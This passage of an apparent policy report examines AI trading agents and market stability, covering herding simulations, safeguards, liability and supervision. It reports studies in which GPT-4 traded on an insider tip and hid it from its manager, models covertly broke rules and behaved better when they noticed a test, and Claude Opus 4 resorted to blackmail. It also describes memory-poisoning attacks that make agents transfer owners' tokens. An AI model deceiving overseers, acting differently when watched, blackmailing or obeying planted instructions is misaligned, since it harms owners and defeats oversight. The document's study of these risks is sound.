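- **Volatility targets.** Half of the agents reduce a client's shares when the portfolio becomes too volatile. A client with 60% in shares has a limit of 12% a year. If volatility rises to 16%, the agent sells a quarter of the shares.
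- **Loss limits.** Three in ten agents halve a client's shares after a 15% loss from the peak, and buy back once the client has recovered half of the loss.

Clients also talk to their agents more after big market moves, and the agents trade at once. On a quiet day about 10% of clients talk to their agents, compared with 40% after a move twice the usual size.

Kohli measured how far the agents alone pushed the market down over five days, at the level exceeded in only the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The always-on agents' falls were about one and a half to nearly two times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only that would have missed the problem.

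### Why shared rules mattered more than shared models

Moving clients to different AI companies did not reduce these market-wide falls, because the risk rules all react to the same measure of volatility and sell everything at once, whichever company's model a client uses. By contrast, an agent that rates software companies above banks sells bank shares and buys software shares, so little money leaves the market as a whole even if every agent agrees.

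The shape of the price impact adds to this. Suppose two shares each typically move 2% a day, and agents have bought a full day's volume of one, raising it 2%, and sold a full day's volume of the other, lowering it 2%. The risk rules then sell half a day's volume of each. By the square-root formula, the first falls by 0.59 points and the second by 0.45, whereas each would have fallen by 1.41 without the earlier trades. When Kohli made impact proportional to volume, this cushioning disappeared and shared views made no clear difference. His finding that model variety doesn't help therefore holds under both formulas, but the hint that it might slightly hurt depends on the square root.

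Model variety helped when a single company's model went wrong. When false information reached only the agents of the largest company, which had 80% of clients, the market fell by 1.05%. The market fell by 0.19% when the same error reached only the agents of one of ten equal companies. If the false information reached every model, variety made almost no difference.

Kohli then tested each safeguard separately on identical simulated markets and clients. The ranges are 95% intervals. The last column is the change in clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk.

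| Safeguard | Change in the agents' worst falls | Change for clients, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI companies | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| More personal views | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Random noise added to views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different risk settings for each client | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
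| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

The noise made agents trade constantly, which cost clients money and made price falls worse. The cap limited agents to 10% of a day's normal volume once their trading passed 20%. It took effect on about 15% of days when used alone, and on under 1% when Kohli combined it with the other two measures. The lower rate is better because the cap then interferes with fewer ordinary trades.

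The best remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. Varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65% when every agent used a volatility target, but made no clear difference when they all used loss limits. Slower selling worked better for loss limits, cutting the worst falls by 34%. When clients have different loss limits, one group's sales can push prices down to the next group's limit. Selling slowly gives the market time to absorb each group's sales before that happens.

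In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points. The three safeguards together reduced the extra fall to 2.5 percentage points. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents did not deepen the low, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

### How far to trust the wealth-management results

Varying the risk settings probably helps partly because the baseline limits are so uniform. Each client's volatility limit is proportional to the share of the portfolio in equities, so nearly all of the limits begin to take effect when the market's volatility passes about 20% a year. Real advisers' rules are unlikely to be that uniform, so varying them would probably achieve less.

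The simulated agents also form their views by formula and mostly swap one share for another. In Wang and Saxena's tests, real language models that read a false report usually sold the whole holding. News about tariffs or a war could lead many agents to sell shares in general. The choice of model would then matter for the whole market, as it did in Kohli's false-information test. Kohli also left out traders who anticipate the agents' selling and could lessen or worsen its effects.

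The sizes of the falls are less reliable than the comparisons between them. The baseline fall was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another, but the combined safeguards cut the worst falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative assumptions that Kohli tried. The cost to clients is less certain. Varying the settings lowered their return by 0.02 points, but the interval includes a loss of 0.3 points a year, about what a cheap automated adviser charges.

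Giving agents different information may make them act more alike, contrary to what designers expect. In the mutual-fund experiment, copies of R1 were divided over the cutoff when they had identical information but settled on the same one when their private estimates differed slightly.

To run a cap like Kohli's, supervisors would need to know the agents' total trading across all firms, but not any individual client's trades. Each firm could add up its own clients' orders, and the supervisor would receive only a grand total, with random noise added to protect privacy. With ten million clients, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the cap was triggered on an extra 23% of days. Totals like these, combined with public prices and an estimate of price impact, were also far better than the number and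 size of AI companies at predicting which of 240 simulated markets would have the worst falls.

### Testing before deployment

European rules already require firms to try out a trading program away from the live market, launch it with cautious limits, and test their systems each year at twice the busiest level of the last six months. These tests help against faults like Knight's, but a firm can test only its own program. The consortium's June minutes include suggestions for testing across firms and for exercises that play out possible failures. Another gap, mentioned in its February minutes, is that AI suppliers often update their models at short notice, so the version a firm tested may not be the version that trades.

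In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" to AI in finance, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England disagreed, replying that it was running simulations and that its tests would focus on herding.

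In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a simulation project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments. Researchers will give the same task to managers that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that make the language models' decisions more or less alike. The partners also plan to study stress, test ways of changing the agents' behaviour, and publish a working prototype and a report. Business Quarter reported in late November that the project was under way, but gave no results.

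The comparison with fixed rules is the most useful part of the design. If the language models herd no more than a simple volatility rule does, the case for targeting rules instead of models gets stronger. But portfolio managers usually trade over days, so the project may reveal little about market makers that withdraw within seconds. The models may also behave differently if they detect signs that the market is a test.

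Bailey has asked governments to do more testing of the most advanced AI models before public release (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). Such tests could at least show that a model sells in response to an unsourced report. Because many agents share a few models, a supplier that fixed this problem before release would fix it for all its customers at once.

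## Alignment, responsibility and oversight

Testing a model before release can show whether it does what its owner wants. But a market can break down even when every agent does so, and testing agents one at a time is a poor way to find that problem.

### Two kinds of failure

An agent is misaligned when it does something its owner would not approve of. Denton, a member of the Bank of England's payments staff, gives an example in the blog post *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* A Washington Post journalist's AI agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, although its safeguards should have made it ask him first.

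In a collective failure, every agent does its job, but their combined actions cause damage. Suppose 100 people each own 1,000 shares of a company at $50, and selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by 5 cents. After a worrying headline, each person's agent calculates that avoiding the risk of holding the shares is worth $100 to its owner. Selling would cost about $25, because the shares would sell for an average of 2.5 cents below $50. So all the agents sell, which pushes the price down to $45, and the average owner gives up $2,500 to avoid a risk that was worth only $100 to avoid.

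Each sale costs the agent's owner $25 and lowers the value of everyone else's 99,000 shares by 5 cents each, or $4,950 in total. The agent counts only the $25 because it works for one owner. Owners who can wait lose nothing if the price recovers, but those who have borrowed or need cash that day take a permanent loss.

In April 2025 the Bank of England described the same problem among firms. A firm can manage its own risks well and still contribute to a crisis if it lacks the information or the incentive to consider the whole system. The Dutch regulator AFM warned that sound models can amplify one another and produce outcomes that no participant can foresee or control.

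The usual ways of checking agents differ in which failure they can find:

| Check | Finds an agent that breaks its owner's rules? | Finds obedient agents that sell together? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer one agent a forbidden trade and watch | Yes, unless it recognises the test | No |
| Read one firm's decision logs | Often | No, since each sale looks sensible |
| Run many agents in one simulated market | Sometimes | Yes, if the mix resembles the real one |
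| Compare orders across firms | Rarely | Yes, but usually afterwards |

Testing a single agent can still give a clue to market-wide risk. Wang and Saxena tested models one at a time and found that they sold on an unsourced report. But when one account sells 300 shares on a bad rumour, it looks like caution, and the selling becomes dangerous only when hundreds of other agents do the same.

### A trader that hid its reasons

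In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran the best-known test of a misaligned trading agent. They had GPT-4 run a simulated stock portfolio and told it that management disapproved of insider trading. They put it under pressure with a message that the company was doing badly and a string of failed searches for good trades. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger.

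GPT-4 traded on the insider tip in about three quarters of the runs. When its manager asked for its reasoning, it usually left out the tip and credited the trade to market trends. It broke the rule less often, but still sometimes, when the researchers eased the pressure or explicitly forbade insider trading.

Later models did better on tests of this kind, though partly because they recognised them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information across a wide set of tasks. o3 did so 13% of the time, and extra training against deception cut this to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which explains part of the improvement. Anthropic found a similar effect that year in a simulated office, where Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of cases when it concluded that the situation was real and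 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test.

Neither 2025 study centred on trading, and both used models that companies have since replaced, but officials were still raising the concern in 2026. In June, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who deny what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cited recent incidents as further evidence that both single agents and groups of them are hard to align and control.

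Outsiders can also make a well-behaved agent act against its owner's interests. AFM describes research on crypto-trading agents that store messages and past events as long-term memory. An attacker who plants instructions in this memory can make the agent transfer its owner's tokens. These instructions persist between sessions, so the agent may pass a test and still empty the account days later.

### Learning to profit from stress

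In an April 2025 paper, the Bank of England warned that trading models might learn that they earn more during market stress, and then act to make stress more likely. It didn't report any cases of this happening.

A market maker's program could learn through trial and error to stop quoting so that spreads widen. Suppose it earns 1 cent a share on 100,000 shares on a calm day, or $1,000. If it stops quoting in the morning, it gives up $500, but the thinner market becomes volatile and spreads widen. In the afternoon it trades only 40,000 shares but earns 4 cents on each, or $1,600. A program that plans ahead would learn to choose the more profitable day. This works only if few others are quoting, because otherwise a rival would take the morning's business and keep the market calm. The planning programs in Dou and Goldstein's experiments learned something comparable when they pushed prices up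 in order to sell to trend followers.

Whether a trading program is misaligned depends on what its owner wants. An owner who asked for profit might be pleased with a program that earns it. In 2024, Hall discussed the gap between a trader's goal of earning a return and the public's interest in a stable and efficient market. A program will pursue whatever measure its developer puts into its goal. Developers can adjust the goal by having people rate the program's choices, but Hall pointed out that this leaves the firm with a goal that nobody has written down or fully knows.

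### Proving intent

Regulators who suspect collusion have traditionally looked for evidence that the traders communicated or meant to collude. Goldstein explains that this made sense because people find it hard to keep up a conspiracy without talking to each other, so a lack of messages was fair evidence that there was no conspiracy. But learning programs can settle into collusion or manipulation without any messages or plan, so regulators using the same test would clear them.

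American law on spoofing is hard to apply to AI agents because the offence depends on what the trader intended, and in 2013 the CFTC wrote that recklessness is not enough. Sarao's emails to programmers helped to show his intent. If a program had instead discovered by trial and error that placing large sell orders and cancelling them in time let it buy more cheaply, it would have placed the same orders and done the same harm, but there would be no emails and no person who had chosen the strategy.

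Goldstein concludes that regulators may need a different approach for algorithms, and that the case is stronger for manipulation, which makes prices more volatile. He doesn't draft a new rule, but the obvious candidate is to judge trading by its effects. European market-abuse law already does this to some extent, since it covers orders that give a false or misleading signal even if nobody meant them to. The legal gap for manipulation is therefore narrower in Europe than in the United States. The gap for collusion remains wide in both, because competition law generally requires some form of agreement or coordination.

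An effects test for collusion needs a benchmark for what traders would earn if they competed. Dou and colleagues could calculate this in their simulation, but nobody can do so for a real market. Wide spreads may mean that market makers are colluding, or that they fear trading with someone better informed. A rule against high profits would also punish firms that are good at forecasting.

Regulators could test for collusion as researchers have, by putting two firms' programs in a simulated market, forcing one to trade heavily, and checking whether the other punishes it. This would detect collusion that depends on punishment but miss over-pruning, in which programs hold back after bad luck and punish nobody. Regulators would also need working copies of the programs, which firms guard closely.

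The law has another gap when someone manipulates the information that agents read. AFM suggests that the European ban on "any other behaviour" that misleads the market may need a new interpretation to cover poisoned data and planted misinformation. The person responsible does intend to deceive, so the usual evidence exists, but they may never place a misleading order.

### Who answers for an agent

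Firms could be liable for whatever their systems do, whether or not anyone intended it. AFM takes this position and holds that using a self-learning model doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility. It proposes that every agent able to place, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a named person or company that answers for it. If an agent creates other agents, they would inherit its regulatory status, so a firm couldn't escape the rules by having one agent launch another.

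Hall gave a good argument in 2024 for holding managers responsible when a model's complexity causes harm. A manager who uses a complex model has chosen it over a simpler one, so the manager is responsible for that choice and can't plead that the model behaved differently from its explanation. Britain already has a regime that makes named senior managers personally accountable, and the Bank of England lists it among the rules that apply to AI trading.

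Strict responsibility has practical advantages over rewriting the law on intent. A regulator doesn't have to inspect the model or decide whether a program can have intent. Because the firm is liable for the program's mistakes, it has a reason to test the program, set limits on it and monitor it. The two approaches can also be combined, with liability covering harm to clients and counterparties and an effects test covering harm to the market.

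Responsibility is harder to assign when the owner is a shopper or a small investor. Denton sets out three legal approaches, each of which puts the burden on someone different:

| Who pays | Argument for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person or firm using the agent | They chose it and gave it instructions | A small investor can't inspect a model |
| The company that built the model | It can correct a fault for all its customers | It may not know the customer's instructions or holdings |
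| The platform that hosts the agent | It can block actions and keep records | It may see the order but not the reason |

According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers questions of liability and compensation for agents' transactions unresolved. Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

Liability does much less to address collective failure. In the example of 100 owners, each sale caused 5 cents of a $5 fall, and each owner was entitled to sell. Making them pay for the crash would mean fining people for selling shares. Regulators have handled a similar problem in banking by requiring the largest banks to hold extra capital, because their failure would hurt others. They could likewise impose a higher charge on a trading firm whose agents trade much like everyone else's. To set the charge, regulators would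 have to measure how alike the agents are, and they don't yet have the data.

### What supervisors can see

In April 2025, the Bank of England said its sources for monitoring AI include its survey of firms, a consortium of outside experts, conversations with traders, supervisors' contact with firms, and market data. It acknowledged that AI is hard to monitor with these sources because firms use it inside many processes and its effects may not show up in the usual figures. It listed possible additions, such as reports of AI incidents and exercises that cover the whole financial system. Britain also has rules, finalised in November 2024, for overseeing outside suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Bank said some suppliers of AI models could eventually come under them.

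Most of the oversight gap would close if supervisors could see which firm uses which model, what information each agent received, what orders it placed, and how often people overrode it. An agent's own account of its reasons can't replace these records, because it may be false, as GPT-4's explanations were.

If staff reverse only one order in 10,000, the agent may be excellent, or staff may not be checking its orders. A firm can find out by occasionally adding deliberately bad orders to the review queue, with software that stops them from reaching the market, and counting how many the staff catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons.

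Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything agents do, and a simple calculation supports her. An agent that decides every four minutes, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation, makes about 98 decisions in a 6.5-hour trading day. A supervisor who spent one minute on each decision could handle four agents. At that rate, Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would need about 37,500 supervisors.

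People can oversee trading agents by setting limits in advance, approving only unusual orders and checking a sample of the rest. If 1% of decisions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the chance is 3%. Sampling therefore usually finds common faults and misses rare ones, and it finds faults only after the trade. Months of ordinary decisions may not include any reaction to a false headline, so sampling them would not show how an agent handles one.

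Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that even good records would be enough. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think but people may be unable to understand the agents, which would make misalignment undetectable. He recommends keeping some markets separate as a human fallback. His argument is persuasive about an agent's goals, which nobody can infer from its orders, but seems too pessimistic about its behaviour. Dou and colleagues discovered how their programs colluded by removing one input and watching profits fall, without needing the programs to explain their decisions. Supervisors could test a working copy of a firm's agent in the same way, although an agent that recognised the test could defeat it.

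### How regulators' views have changed

In October 2025 Hall told a committee of the British Parliament that the Bank of England currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he said the Bank's job was to monitor whether AI was growing as expected and whether the Bank had missed a risk, such as herding. If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

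The tone changed over the following year. In its 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because more firms intended to use advanced AI. In June Breeden said the question was now whether the system could observe and contain what models did, as well as whether firms could use them well. She added that agents could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from those of public policy.

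That same month the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter reports that there are 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Most are steps a firm can take with its own systems. They should help against misaligned agents, but a firm could follow all of them and still sell at the same moment as its rivals.

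On November 11 Hall gave a Bank of England speech, "Principals and Agents", at a workshop on quantitative finance. The title uses economists' terms for an owner and someone who acts on the owner's behalf. Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reported. Two weeks later the Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions, but it called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

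Hall's 2025 statement is consistent with these warnings. He was describing what firms were doing at the time, and even in the October 2026 survey only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. Any disagreement is about how much warning regulators will get. Monitoring first and acting later works if the use of agents grows gradually, but less well if thousands of customers can switch on an agent in the same month or if the danger stays hidden until a shock.

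### Writing stability into an agent's goal

Breeden asked whether agents' objectives could include the aims of public policy. For the 100 owners, this would mean that each agent counts some of the $4,950 loss its sale causes to others. The agent would then sell only as long as the benefit to its owner, 10 cents a share, exceeded the cost to the owner plus the weighted cost to everyone else:

| Weight on other people's losses | Shares each agent sells | Fall in price if all 100 do so |
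|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $5.00 |
| 1% | 1,000 | $5.00 |
| 1.5% | 515 | $2.58 |
| 2% | 20 | $0.10 |

A small weight is enough here because so many other shares are affected, but the right weight is hard to find. At 1% nothing changes, and just above 2% the agent won't sell at all, even if the headline is true and the company is in trouble. If the company is in trouble, its price should fall, and agents that hold back would keep it too high and leave buyers overpaying. The agent would have to tell a justified fall from an overreaction, which is what traders find hardest in a crisis.

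Owners have little reason to choose an agent that gives weight to market stability. If it waits while others sell, its owner bears the loss. An investor comparing two products would pick the one that sells early, so regulators would have to make that weight compulsory. They would then have to verify it inside models they can't easily read, whereas they could check a cap on selling from the orders alone.

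Language models would probably follow an instruction to keep markets stable. Lopez-Lira's agents kept to their roles even when doing so lost them money, and a few sentences in the prompt greatly reduced overpricing in Ouyang and Sui's market. But if every agent receives the same stabilising rule, they will all share any mistake in it. Narrow prohibitions look more promising than a general duty like this. A rule such as "never place an order you plan to cancel" is easier to write and test, and it doesn't deprive the agent's owner of anything they were entitled to.

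### Control through payments

Denton proposes using the payment system to control agents after companies release them. An agent that can spend money can hire people, buy computing power and advertise, so restricting its access to money would limit what it can do. Payments also pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already have to watch for money laundering and block people under sanctions. Denton suggests that regulators could require owners to register the accounts their agents control, limit the value or purpose of agents' payments, flag unusual payments, and prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Regulators could relax the controls if the fears prove exaggerated.

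An agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that regulators could watch the exchanges where people convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money, since most goods and wages still involve ordinary money. This is reasonable for an agent that buys things in the ordinary economy, but weaker for one that only trades tokens and may not need ordinary money for months. AFM raises a related worry that more autonomous agents could give people a reason to bypass brokers and set up unauthorised venues where agents trade directly with each other.

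Payment controls would work better against misaligned agents than against market crashes. An agent's panic selling happens inside a brokerage account, and in the United States the money normally changes hands one business day later. By the time a payment system detected anything unusual, the price would already have fallen.

Caps on agents' transfers could do more against bank runs, which the Financial Policy Committee fears agents could speed up. Suppose a million customers each keep $10,000 at a bank, and their agents all decide to move it after a rumour. The bank would lose $10 billion in an afternoon. If agents could move only $1,000 a day from each account, it would lose $1 billion a day, and the bank and its regulator would have more than a week to respond. Customers could still move the rest themselves, so the cap would slow the run only while they left the decision to their agents.
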